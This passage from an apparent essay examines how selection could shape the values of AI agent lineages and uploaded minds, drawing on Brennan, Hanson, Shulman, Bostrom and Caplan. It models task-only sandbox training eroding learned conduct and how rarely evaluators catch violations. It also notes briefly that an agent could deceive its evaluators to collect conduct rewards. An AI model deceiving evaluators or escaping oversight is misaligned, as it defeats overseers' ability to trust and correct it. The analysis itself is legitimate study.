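| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure. Among Llama 2 agents, the group that overturned M was actually a majority, at two thirds of the population. Ashery and colleagues compare these figures with a threshold of about 25% in a similar experiment on people, and with theoretical estimates of 10% to 40%. Their own figures come from ten runs per condition, except for Llama 3, which had only three runs and whose agents had shorter memories.

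Testing one agent alone would not have revealed these differences. When agents had no memories, none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference between Q and M, but the bias appeared as they played. After two failed games in which it had tried M and then Q, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M next 85% of the time. When it had tried Q and then M, it chose Q next only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this one pushed all 40 of the Llama 3.1 groups to M.

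In this experiment, however, agents imitate each other but do not reproduce or die. A low score affects what an agent does next but not how many copies of it exist, and the experimenters fixed the number of committed agents. In a population under selection, a committed minority below its critical mass would keep failing to coordinate and would lose copies. It could last long enough to convert the others only if somebody replaced those copies. The thresholds also come from 2023 and 2024 models choosing arbitrary letters, so they are a poor guide to how many agents it would take to change a convention about honesty or leisure.

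### Shocks that hit every copy

A variant can gain share for many generations and still lose in the long run if its growth varies too much. For example, a lineage might double in good generations and shrink to 40% of its size in bad ones, with the two equally common. Its average growth factor is 1.2, which is higher than a rival's steady 1.05. But one good and one bad generation multiply its size by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. After twenty generations, half of them bad, the lineage is about 11% of its original size, while the rival has grown to 2.65 times its own.

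Growth compounds across generations, so long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of the growth factors. For the variable lineage this is √0.8, or about 0.89. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a lineage that maximizes its average log growth also maximizes its geometric mean fitness. The geometric mean matters when all the copies prosper or suffer together. If their fortunes were independent, about half would prosper in every generation, and the ordinary average would be the right measure.

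This difference drives the model of Brennan and colleagues, in which copies choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards the same choice for every copy in a lineage, and only the copies that made it reproduce, leaving m offspring each. If a share f of the copies chooses the task and the environment rewards the task in a proportion p of generations, average log growth is

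G(f) = ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative, p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), to zero gives f = p, so the lineage grows fastest if it divides its copies in the same proportions as the environment divides its rewards. Gamblers call this the Kelly rule for dividing a stake among several possible outcomes.

In the paper's main example, the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%. The table below adds the assumption that each successful copy leaves two offspring. The last column gives a lineage's size after 100 generations, 80 of which reward the task, relative to its starting size.

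| Copies choosing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Log growth per generation | Size after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.19 | 235 million |
| 95% | 77% | 0.05 | 200 |
| 99% | 79.4% | −0.24 | less than one ten-billionth |
| 100% | 80% | minus infinity | 0 |

A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of succeeding, but a lineage of such copies dies out, on average, in the fifth generation. The 80/20 lineage is less successful in most generations, but a fifth of its copies survive when conduct is rewarded.

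A rare task-only variant can appear to be taking over for a while. Suppose it makes up one agent in a thousand and the rest belong to an 80/20 lineage. In a generation that rewards the task, the variant doubles and the 80/20 lineage grows by a factor of 1.6, so the ratio of the variant to the lineage rises by a quarter. Ten such generations in a row raise the variant's share from 0.1% to 0.9%. It needs 31 in a row to reach half the population, and the chance of such a run is about one in a thousand.

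Making bad generations less frequent doesn't improve the variant's chances against a lineage that adjusts its own mixture. If the environment rewards conduct only 1% of the time and the rival keeps 1% of its copies on conduct, the variant needs about 690 good generations in a row to reach half the population, and its chance of getting them is still about one in a thousand.

This is consistent with Bostrom if "fitness-maximizing" means having the highest long-run growth, because the 80/20 lineage is then the fitness-maximizer. That lineage still keeps some copies following a rule that usually wipes them out. The rule survives as insurance for the lineage, and only in proportion to how often the environment favors it.

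A population can reach the right mixture without any agent learning it. Brennan and colleagues consider many lineages, each with a fixed value of f, with every value between 0 and 1 equally common at the start. After n generations, k of which reward the task, selection moves the population's average value of f to (k + 1)/(n + 2). If 80 of 100 generations reward the task, the average is 79%. A single agent that counted past rewards and updated its behaviour by Bayes' rule would arrive at the same figure.

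### How task-only training reverses learned conduct

The same counting rule shows how quickly agents could lose conduct they had learned. Brennan and colleagues imagine a situation in which people never reward the task, such as a request to share a document that an assistant should keep private. A lineage encounters the situation n_H times and sees conduct rewarded each time. Its owners then move it to a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer rewards finished tasks and ignores conduct. After n encounters there, the share of copies that break the rule is

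f = (n + 1)/(n_H + n + 2)

This reaches one half when n = n_H. Reversing the effect of lessons in good conduct takes an equal number of lessons in the opposite direction.

Individual violations appear much sooner. If an evaluator checks one random copy at each encounter, the number of encounters needed for a better-than-even chance of finding a violation grows only with the square root of n_H. That number is 4 after 10 lessons, 12 after 100 and 37 after 1,000. Checking more copies at each encounter finds a violation sooner. An operator could therefore see a few violations in a lineage that still mostly follows the rule, or none in a small sample while the lineage is changing.

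These results assume that the agent gives old and new experience equal weight. In another version of the model, the agent moves a tenth of the way towards the latest rewarded choice after every encounter. Seven encounters in the sandbox are then enough to make at least half the copies break the rule, however long the earlier training lasted. To keep following the rule, such an agent would need to keep returning to an environment that rewarded good conduct.

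Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks. They trained the networks first in a simulated human environment, with about 139 encounters per situation, and then in a sandbox. A network that learned to predict which choice the environment would reward, and kept training on its whole history, had only a 12% probability of breaking the rule after 21 sandbox encounters per situation. For networks with the same goal that trained only on the newest example, the probability exceeded 97% after three or four encounters per situation.

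Another kind of network learned to repeat its own rewarded actions. When it could practice on its full history, it kept following the rule throughout the sandbox training. But it had also learned to always choose the more frequently rewarded action, which in the model would eventually kill its lineage. The experiments did not include language models, and the authors propose testing whether the results hold for them.

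An absolute prohibition would prevent the reversal, since no amount of sandbox training could change it, but it could also cause the lineage to die out. If people actually reward the forbidden action in 5% of encounters, a lineage that never takes it dies after an average of 20 encounters. In this model, a prohibition is safe only if the environment never rewards breaking it.

### When the mixture stops being best

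The 80/20 result depends heavily on all copies facing the same reward at the same time. If each copy served a customer with independent tastes, the lineage would have some successes in every generation and would grow fastest by always choosing the task. Brennan and colleagues calculate that when the reward is common to all copies in half the generations and independent in the rest, the lineage grows fastest with 88% of its copies on the task. If the reward is common in only a tenth of generations, that share rises to 97%. A platform that applies one policy to every agent therefore favours a more varied lineage than a market of separate customers does.

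Keeping some copies that follow the rule also helps a lineage only if failure greatly reduces a copy's offspring. If copies that break the rule keep 10% of their usual offspring when the environment rewards conduct, the best share of copies to put on the task rises from 80% to 89%. If they keep 20% or more, the best share is 100%. Backups could have a similar effect. Suppose that after any failure, on the task or on conduct, backups restored a quarter of the offspring a success would have produced. Under the paper's formula, the lineage would again grow fastest with all its copies on the task and none following the rule.

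The model assumes that a lineage is large enough to divide its copies exactly. If ten copies each choose the task with a probability of 80%, all ten will choose it in about 11% of generations, and the lineage ends if conduct is rewarded in one of those generations. A small lineage would do better to assign the choices deliberately.

Survival also depends on what the copies inherit. In the model, they inherit the policy of mixing rather than their parent's choice. If they inherited the choice, any generation that rewarded the task would leave only copies that always chose it, and the next change in rewards would wipe them out. This is a practical concern with exact copying, because identical programs given the same inputs and random numbers behave the same way. To mix, the lineage would have to give its copies different random numbers or instructions.

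Finally, the agents cannot influence what the environment rewards. An agent that deceived its evaluators might collect the reward for good conduct while finishing the task, and then it would not need to divide its copies between the two.

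## Uploads that accept copying, low wages and deletion

In the models so far, each type's growth rate is an input. Among uploads, it would depend on who wants copies, who will pay for them and the lowest wage the copies will accept. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* examines which values these choices would favour. Until the discussion turns to wealth, fitness here means the rate at which an upload's running copies multiply.

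### From one lawyer to ten thousand

Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and any unique possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living. That would require the copy's wage, plus interest on any savings it started with, to cover some minimum standard of living.

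The copy could also start in debt. If w is the yearly wage, m the least she would want a copy to have after paying interest, L the loan that buys its computer and r the interest rate, she agrees when

w ≥ m + rL

Suppose that a computer costs $10,000 and never wears out, lenders charge 10% a year, power and space cost $3,000 a year, and she wants each copy to have at least $1,000 a year for itself. Then m is $4,000 and rL is $1,000, so she agrees to a copy at any wage of $5,000 a year or more. If contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year when she arrives, a copy that has paid for its computer can save $96,000 a year, enough to buy a computer for another copy every 38 days.

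Fourteen doublings turn one uploaded lawyer into more than 10,000. At 38 days per doubling, this takes about a year and a half, though loans from outside lenders could speed it up. The copies already have the original's legal training. The main obstacle is the cost of computers, because each doubling requires about as many new ones as all the earlier doublings combined.

Wages would fall as the number of copies grew, and this would slow the growth. At a wage of $14,000, a copy needs a year to save for another computer. At $5,000 it needs ten years. A new copy then returns 10% a year on the cost of its computer, which only just covers the interest, so copying stops.

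Most uploads might reject this reasoning, but Hanson argues that a few who accept it are enough to drive wages down, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Employers in an ordinary labour market have to raise pay if most workers refuse it, but here they could hire more copies of an upload who accepts. The wage for contract lawyers would fall to nearly the lowest that any of these uploads would take. Many former contract lawyers would lose their jobs even as the number of contract lawyers rose, and a large fraction of the new ones would be copies of the same upload.

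The lowest wage here means the lowest price for a given amount of work. An uploaded lawyer who needs $5,000 a year and drafts 100 contracts must charge $50 per contract. Another who needs $6,000 but drafts 150 can charge $40, so her copies take over the trade. An upload who likes some comfort can therefore outcompete a more frugal one if she is sufficiently more productive.

Uploads that succeeded in one trade could also move into others. If the wage in a trade exceeded an upload's minimum by more than the cost of learning the work, copies could borrow money to learn it. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a new brain cost far more than copying an existing upload.

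### Which values would spread

Hanson describes two limits that could end the population explosion. The first, set by values, is reached when almost no capable upload thinks a copy is worth making at the current wage. The second, set by subsistence, is reached when living on less would make uploads so much less productive that they couldn't afford even the lower standard of living.

In the lawyer's case, the limits are $1,000 apart because interest, power and space cost $4,000 and she wants another $1,000 for a copy. An equally productive rival who wanted only $100 would accept copies at $4,100. Once the rival's copies had pushed the wage down to that level, the first lawyer would make no more copies of herself.

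Few productive people today would work for subsistence wages, so Hanson agrees that present values would keep wages from falling that far if those values stayed constant. But copying changes which values are common in the population. He expects the dominant values to become those of the few initial uploads with the most extreme values. These would be capable people who value life even when it is hard and will work for the lowest wages. Investors would speed this up by seeking them out, since borrowers who will accept low incomes and have pliable values are the most likely to repay their loans.

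Hanson expected that, over many rounds of copying, selection would favour whatever gives a lineage the highest long-term financial return, so fitness here means growth in wealth. Uploads would give up "frills" that don't contribute enough to productivity. They would also come to accept the deletion of a copy, which Hanson compares to being too drunk to remember a party. On this view, deletion loses only the experiences since the last copy.

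Selection would also work against the desire for children. Early technology probably couldn't build a baby's brain or simulate a child's development, and even when it could, raising a child would be a worse investment than copying a trained adult. Hanson allows that children bring new perspectives, but thinks a large population of adults could usually supply these more cheaply. He also says this desire may be the hardest value to change in uploads, so its decline might depend on founders who already had little of it.

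### Why total wealth could rise as wages fall

A simple production model shows how wages could fall while total wealth rises. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, wages are proportional to A·K^b·L^(a−1), where A is the level of technology, K the capital stock and L the number of workers. Total output is then A·K^b·L^a. If a is 0.6 and nothing else changes, increasing the workforce about 1,800-fold cuts the wage from $100,000 to $5,000 and raises output about 89-fold. If, under competition, the other 40% of output goes to the owners of capital, their income also grows about 89-fold.

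Better technology and more capital would raise wages, but extra capital has diminishing returns as long as b is below one. Wages fall if the number of workers grows fast enough to outweigh both effects.

Hanson defines total wealth as the market value of all capital, including people's ability to earn. An ordinary human would lose most of the value of her labour. She could still gain overall if she owned shares in firms that lend to uploads, and if uploads spent enough of their wages repaying those loans. Someone who owned nothing but the ability to work would lose unless others shared the gains.

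The highly copied uploads would each be poorer too. Hanson doesn't consider this bad from their point of view, since they would have chosen many poorer copies over one richer self, much as parents accept the expense of having children. The comparison is weaker for a copy that later changes its mind, because the original made the decision but the copy has to repay the debt.

### A thousand founders

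In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expanded the article into a book-length forecast. He calls uploads "ems" and uses "clan" for all the copies of one human. He estimates that almost all wages will have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once technicians have scanned about 1,000 humans whose copies compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to em minds. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans.

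A passage from the book, quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, states the assumptions that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organized to avoid competing. According to the passage, workers who are cleverer or healthier than others would no longer earn much more, because the best worker is as easy to copy as any other. Pay would still vary with the cost of training. Employers now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more, but they would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

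Hanson expects the typical em to be about as elite as a billionaire, a head of state or an Olympic gold medallist, and to work perhaps 12 hours of each day it experiences. He predicts that ems would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, calm, married and religious, and to rise early, because these traits correlate with productivity. The inference is less secure for a few exceptional founders than for a large workforce, because a trait that is more common among good workers in general may not be common among the thousand best.

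With so few founders, rare traits would also disappear by chance. If one person in 10,000 has some outlook or talent that doesn't affect productivity, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 founders has it. A trait found in one person in a hundred would probably survive in about ten clans.

Everyday work in the book also depends on a willingness to end. An em starts the day by making "spurs", copies that retire or end when the workday is over. Many of their tasks take about one subjective hour. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the clan loses what they might have learned from the task. He expects spurs to do most work, and ems to regard a spur's end as a part of their lives they choose not to remember. A clan whose members dreaded ending this way would have trouble competing at near-subsistence wages.

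### What could slow or stop the process

Hanson expected early uploads to learn quickly from books, but people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, and the uploads' first colleagues would be humans working at human speed. A lineage would also want to recover its training costs. If training a lawyer costs $1 million, each copy has to earn an extra $100 if there are 10,000 copies, but an extra $100,000 if there is only enough work for ten. Small specialised trades could therefore keep high wages for longer.

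Differences in skill would protect some workers as well. Uploads without good bodies would be poor janitors, so Hanson thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. In creative work, a large family of copies would be at a disadvantage because its members would think alike. But standardized workers might have an advantage in contract law because they could build a common reputation. Demand for variety would leave room for more lineages, but each might still face rivals willing to work for less.

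A copy family could try to keep wages up by limiting its own numbers. Hanson compares this to selling software for much more than another copy costs to make, and suggests that some families would centralize the decision to copy. But if the lawyers agree to stay few enough to earn $20,000 each, anyone who breaks the agreement can create a copy that earns $15,000 more than it needs. In a discussion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a critic pointed out that someone has to enforce such a contract, and that a copy facing death for lack of work has little to lose by undercutting its siblings. Even if every copy kept to the agreement, outsiders could borrow money to learn the trade, so the family could raise wages only by about as much as that training costs.

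Thieves could ignore the family's decision. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves. He expected uploads to become somewhat paranoid about security, perhaps preferring physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in. Governments might forbid copying, but enforcing the ban would require strong surveillance and agreement between countries.

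The argument depends on uploads arriving before engineered agents can do the same work. Peter McCluskey reviewed the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor (2016), and considered it especially uncertain that ems would experience many centuries before anyone built artificial intelligence from scratch, as the book assumes. Engineered agents are already in commercial use, and nobody has made an upload yet. If an agent could do the lawyer's job for less than the $4,000 a year that her computer costs, her copies would find no work, however frugal they were. Hanson replied to such doubts in a later post on Overcoming Bias by arguing that his scenario remains relevant even if working ems collect only 10% of world income.

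### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argues that such a group would be far more productive than a group of uploads who each wanted to survive.

His simplest example relies on people working much better at some times than at others. Operators could regularly save an upload's state and find the moment when it was most productive. Whenever a short task came in, they would run a copy from that moment and delete it afterward. Suppose an upload's average hourly output over a whole day, including sleep, is a quarter of its output in its best hour. Running the best hour 24 times a day would quadruple what its computer produces. It would also mean deleting 24 copies a day, or 240,000 a day on 10,000 computers. For a longer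 job, one copy could learn what the job required and then be copied many times, with each new copy doing a small part.

Shulman thinks the ability to experiment would matter even more. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, keep the best performers as templates and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. The group could then reuse the computers that had run the failed copies.

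A superorganism would also have workers it could trust. It could exhaustively test one saved state in staged situations, observe the software directly, and then make any number of copies with the same loyalties. These copies could agree not to undercut one another without a court to enforce the agreement, which would solve the problem of the lawyers' cartel. The group could then charge enough for its labour to pay for further experiments.

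In a competitive market, wages would just cover the cost of computers, so Shulman argues that even a modest advantage could be decisive. If a self-concerned upload earned just enough to rent a computer for $4,000 a year, a group that was paid the same per task but produced four times as much could offer up to $16,000 for that computer. The self-concerned upload would lose its computer and stop running. The argument is strongest for short tasks that need little new learning. When a worker becomes valuable through long experience with customers or tools, restarting from an old state would be less useful, so the group has to keep the experienced copy or save its state.

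Countries that banned such practices would face competition from countries that allowed them. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons that could destroy the other side but would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Self-concerned uploads on the attacking side would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism might see the loss as routine, and could restore its population with between three and four doublings if it had enough computers.

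### Who would agree to deletion?

Shulman thinks several existing outlooks would give uploads a reason to accept copying, low wages and deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, and people who agree might see replacement by a copy made last night as no worse than losing the memory of an evening. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. That case involves one person with one successor, however, and accepting deletion because a sibling copy will carry on is a further step.

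Other uploads might believe that deletion is death and accept it anyway, like a soldier willing to die for her country. Once uploaded, such a soldier might be willing to die a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

A founder who cared only about her own successors would also have a reason to make them care about each other. Suppose A creates copies B and C and cares equally about both. If B can give up one unit of something to provide C with three, A wants B to do it, but B will refuse if it cares only about its own future. A therefore does better by her own standards if she can train B and C to care equally about one another, perhaps with the educational experiments described above.

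### Hamilton's rule with relatedness one

Biologists use a rule due to William Hamilton to work out when selection favours self-sacrifice:

rb > c

Here c is the reproduction the actor gives up, b is the extra reproduction its relatives gain, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is a half, so a sacrifice can spread only if the sibling gains more than twice what the actor gives up. For exact copies r is one, so a sacrifice can spread whenever the other copies gain more than the actor gives up.

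Suppose a tired copy would earn enough over the next month to pay for one more copy, while a fresh copy on the same computer would earn enough to pay for 1.2. If the tired copy accepts deletion, the cost c is 1 and the benefit b is 1.2. Selection would favour this sacrifice among exact copies but not between siblings, because their relatedness of one half reduces the weighted benefit to 0.6.

Relatedness, r, in Hamilton's rule measures how much more likely the beneficiary is to share the trait than a random competitor for the same resources. While a lineage is one of many, r between its copies can be close to one. If the lineage takes over the market, r between two random members falls to zero. A copy that gives up its computer to another copy then no longer helps the lineage compete against outsiders, because there are none. The willingness to make this sacrifice may persist because copying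 is faithful, but this kind of selection no longer maintains it.

The rule also doesn't specify what a particular copy wants. Two exact copies of a selfish person have the same desires, but if there is only one computer, each wants it for itself. A lineage of self-sacrificing copies has to start with someone who is already self-sacrificing or can become so through training.

In Shulman's scenario, competition removes the individual copy's wish to keep running. The founder's aims could last much longer, because each new copy starts with them, and they might include concern for others as easily as cruelty. Shulman notes that copies of one saved state could staff a whole police force, which might enforce a liberal democratic constitution or an appalling and permanent tyranny. Competition could still erode the founder's aims if groups adopted alterations that raised productivity at some risk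 of insanity or changed values. Play and leisure would persist only if they helped with the work.

### Whether copies would stay loyal

Hanson expected members of a million-copy family to try hard to differ from one another, including in their values. He based this on a claim that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, though he named no study that showed this. He thought some copy families would be very loyal and others would fight constantly.

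Hamilton's rule can be used to estimate how much disloyalty a lineage could have before selection stopped favoring the sacrifice. If the willingness to accept deletion is rare outside the lineage, r is roughly the chance that whoever benefits from the sacrifice still has that trait. In the example where b is 1.2 and c is 1, r has to stay above about 83%. If 1% of the remaining loyal copies lost the trait each day, the loyal share would fall to that level in 18 days and to half in 69 days.

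Shulman proposes replacing copies before they change. A lineage that restarted its members from a saved state every week would stay well above 83%, and copies that ran for an hour would have little time to diverge. Restarting discards part of what the copies learn, so loyalty would be harder to maintain in a trade that rewards long experience.

The copies whose values have changed most are the least likely to accept replacement. If a superorganism deletes 240,000 copies a day and one in a million refuses and gets away, one escapes about every four days. On the open market, an escaped copy would have to compete with the more productive group. It would do better by hiding within the group and using the computers that loyal members give up. The superorganism would therefore need a way to remove members who withdraw their consent, and would no longer consist entirely of volunteers.

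In *The Age of Em*, Hanson relies on incentives as well as affection to explain cooperation within clans. Clan members share a reputation and legal liability, and clans try to keep them from arguing or competing. His earlier article suggested that lenders might turn away any upload with a copy that had deliberately defaulted. A copy that no longer cared about its siblings would still have a reason to behave well if it wanted a loan. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins, and he worries that clan members would favour one another too much in business.

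### Who chooses which uploads get copied

In Hanson's first example, the upload can refuse to be copied, so selection favours people who consider a copy's life worth living at a low wage. Lenders and employers can choose only among those who volunteer. If someone else owns the upload, whether it considers its life worth living affects selection only if it affects the owner's profit.

In a post on the economics of slavery, Caplan (2016) expects ems to be owned. He argues that most humans would not see ems as human, that humans would at first decide which brains to copy, and that owners would choose docile ones. He thinks owners could learn what an em was capable of by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, then threaten the rest with pain if they did worse. As the em population grew, treating ems well would become more expensive, and their docility would make organized rebellion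 unlikely. Caplan considers this a great outcome for humanity because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

In his Econlib review of the book (2016), he asks why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, uncomplaining workaholics with little personal life. In another Econlib post (2016), he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend resources on scaring them.

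A docile em saves its owner only the cost of controlling a resentful one. Suppose a computer costs $4,000 a year. A docile em on it produces $7,000 of work, and a resentful one produces $8,000 but needs $2,000 of supervision. The owner copies the docile em, which makes a profit of $3,000 rather than $2,000. If supervision costs only $500, the resentful em makes $3,500, and the owner copies it instead. If ems are easy to control by threats, as Caplan expects, owners have less reason to select for docility. The population could then keep growing even though its members hate their lives, which is unlikely when uploads can refuse to make copies.

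Caplan's post on slavery answered Hanson's earlier Overcoming Bias post, *The Future of Slavery*. Hanson had found that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, making up about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire. Close control through threats of pain suited simple work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton, but owners gave slaves in complex jobs more freedom and sometimes a share of their earnings. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex and thinks debt would usually motivate workers well enough. He also points out that docility is associated with both neuroticism, which lowers productivity, and agreeableness, which tends to raise it.

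Supervision might also be difficult because ems would run much faster than humans. In a comment on Caplan's post, McCluskey calculated that a human who checked on ordinary em workers once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the ems' time. Owners could use other ems as supervisors, but would then have to trust them.

Low wages also leave owners little to take. An owner who kept the lawyer's computer running could take at most the $1,000 a year she wanted for herself, or $100 from a rival content with that amount. Monitoring could easily cost more than that. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson warned that a law keeping wages above cost would increase the temptation to enslave ems. If the legal minimum were $20,000, a slaveholder who evaded it could take $16,000 a year from each lawyer.

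The dispute depends partly on who the first uploads would be. Caplan holds that "the entire analysis hinges on which people get emulated" and that no standard theory answers the question. Hanson assumes that the first scans destroy the brain and that the people scanned are highly paid volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. They would not volunteer, he reasons, if they expected to become slaves. But he concedes that attitudes could change later. If slavery became legal and someone enslaved a single productive upload, its copies could fill every job in which slavery was profitable.

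## Whether consciousness, play and leisure would pay their way

Hanson's uploads work long hours for little pay, but they still fall in love, make friends and take an occasional holiday. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asks whether even these parts of life would survive competition, and describes two ways in which a rich and technologically advanced society could lose nearly everything that makes life worth living.

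### Bostrom's two scenarios

In the scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload stops doing arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module. Then it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and runs its affairs. Uploads who still do their own thinking are less efficient, so over time they lose out to the others. The process could end with complexes of modules that are far more capable than any human but contain nobody who is conscious. He calls this an uninhabited society, because nobody would be there to benefit from its wealth.

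In the All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, the workers remain conscious, but selection favors those who spend all their time on intense and repetitive work. Love, jokes, art and friendship become rare or disappear.

Bostrom uses these scenarios to undermine what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution's past success gives us good grounds to expect more of it. Some of that success may have been luck, and we would see a record of success even if such luck were rare. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone who wondered about this would still live on one of the remaining 0.1%. Bostrom doesn't predict that either scenario will happen, and he thinks we have no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that future conditions would make them the default.

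### The need for a cheaper design

Both scenarios assume that an agent without the valued trait could do the same work at a lower cost. If no such agent is possible, nobody has a competitive reason to drop the trait.

Outsourcing mental functions to separate modules saves nothing if the modules work badly together. Bostrom acknowledges that a mathematics module might have to be tailored to a particular language module, and both to an executive module. The most efficient unit might then be roughly as large as a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to count on this, because human minds evolved under the constraints of biological neurons. Software modules could be easy to copy and could exchange far more information than two people can by talking.

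For leisure, we can calculate how useful it would have to be. Suppose an agent spends a fraction c of its running time on leisure, and this raises its output per working hour by a fraction b. It produces as much as an otherwise identical agent that never stops working if

(1 − c)(1 + b) = 1, or b = c/(1 − c)

To match the output of an agent that never stops working, one that takes a tenth of its time off has to be 11% more productive while it works, and one that takes a third off has to be 50% more productive. When wages are near subsistence, even a small shortfall matters. If a computer costs $4,000 a year and its upload earns $4,200, losing 1% of those earnings cuts the money left for making copies by about a fifth.

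In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes how employers might turn ordinary uploads into cheaper workers. They could simulate a stimulant's effect in chosen parts of the brain, with no body to suffer side effects and a backup to restore if the mind broke down. They could test each change on thousands of copies, and increase the dose if a worker started thinking about philosophy on the job. Alexander worries even more about wireheading, the direct control of the brain's reward centres, because an employer could use it to make a worker want nothing except to finish the current task.

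Alexander compares a world of fully modified ems to an "Ascended Economy", his name for a future he finds in the writings of Nick Land. In his example, a battery company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. It now sells to companies whose trucks carry raw materials to other companies, instead of to parents driving children to soccer practice. The economy keeps growing, but no longer for anyone's benefit. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between the two worlds, and he isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious.

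### Traits that help with work

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander underestimates how useful human behaviour is. Breaks make people more productive, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. People whose minds wander neglect their current task but may notice a hidden problem or opportunity. Workers who attend to office politics and social relations often do better than those who focus only on their immediate tasks, and love and sex can help form and maintain those relations.

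These observations are about human workers, who can't be restarted or copied. If an upload gets tired, its operator could replace it with a rested copy from a saved state, as in Shulman's superorganisms. If play leads to a useful discovery, one copy could make it and then serve as the template for the rest. A lineage of 10,000 might need only ten members who play and explore, and play would then survive only as their specialised occupation. It would be more common in trades where every copy faces new problems, since one copy's discoveries would be less useful to the others.

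Friendship helps people cooperate when they can't check up on one another. Copies from a thoroughly tested saved state would need it less, but it might still be valuable between copies from different lineages. Humour can make a team work better, and customers might pay for it. But an agent could sell jokes without finding anything funny, so demand for humour would preserve the ability to tell jokes more reliably than the capacity to be amused. Whether any valuable ability requires consciousness depends on what consciousness is, which is disputed.

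### Traits that advertise quality

Activities with no obvious practical use, such as dancing, writing poetry and throwing parties, may be costly signals. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit peacock can survive with, so peahens can rely on it as evidence of fitness. Similarly, a person who is witty or throws lavish parties may be showing intelligence, wealth or good connections.

A signal of this kind works if it costs more to fake than a faker would gain. Suppose a client will pay $100 extra for a quick-witted agent, and a convincing display of wit costs a quick agent $60 and a slow one $150. Only the quick agent would profit from the display. If playfulness were the cheapest such display, it could pay for itself even without contributing to the work.

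Bostrom considers this possibility hard to rule out, but he gives three reasons to doubt it. One is that many of nature's flamboyant displays exist to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. Displays would still have other audiences, however. Bostrom says they can reveal the quality of an individual's allies and a willingness to fight, which would interest partners and rivals. An upload that wanted a loan to pay for a copy would also have to impress the lender.

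He also expects auditing to replace display. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and an auditing firm might one day inspect a mind directly. In the example, if an auditor could certify quick wits for $5, the quick agent would have no reason to spend $60 on a performance. This seems to be his strongest objection where the quality is easy to test, such as speed or savings. Loyalty under unforeseen circumstances is harder to certify, and an agent with trade secrets might refuse inspection. Costly displays would be most likely to survive where auditors couldn't inspect a mind or couldn't understand what they found.

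Finally, a costly signal need not be worth anything in itself. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth. Digital agents could likewise prove their wealth by using computing time on pointless calculations. Even if signalling lasts, the surviving signals may not be music or jokes.

The argument from signalling is even weaker for inner experience, because an audience responds only to what it can observe. Friendship could survive without affection as a demanding commitment, such as years of help that a false friend wouldn't give. Consciousness could work as a signal only if unconscious agents found conscious behaviour hard to imitate, and in that case consciousness would already be useful.

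### Traits that are hard to remove

A trait that doesn't help an upload work or impress others might still survive if removing it would damage something useful. At first, nobody would know how to delete an upload's sense of humour without harming its judgement. Play may depend on the same mechanisms as curiosity, and friendship on the same mechanisms as the ability to understand colleagues. Consciousness could be especially hard to remove, because nobody knows which processes in the brain produce it.

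How long this protection lasts depends on how quickly the research would pay for itself. Suppose finding a safe way to remove a trait costs $10 million and saves 1% of each copy's $4,000 annual computer bill. With 10,000 copies, the saving is $400,000 a year, so the research takes 25 years to pay for itself. With 10 million copies, the research pays for itself in about nine days. A commenter on Overcoming Bias similarly argued that a company would have no reason to refuse an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power.

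Hanson answers that human behaviours and mental modules arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so repairing and repurposing them makes more sense than starting from scratch. He applies this to the early em era and offers no long-term assurances.

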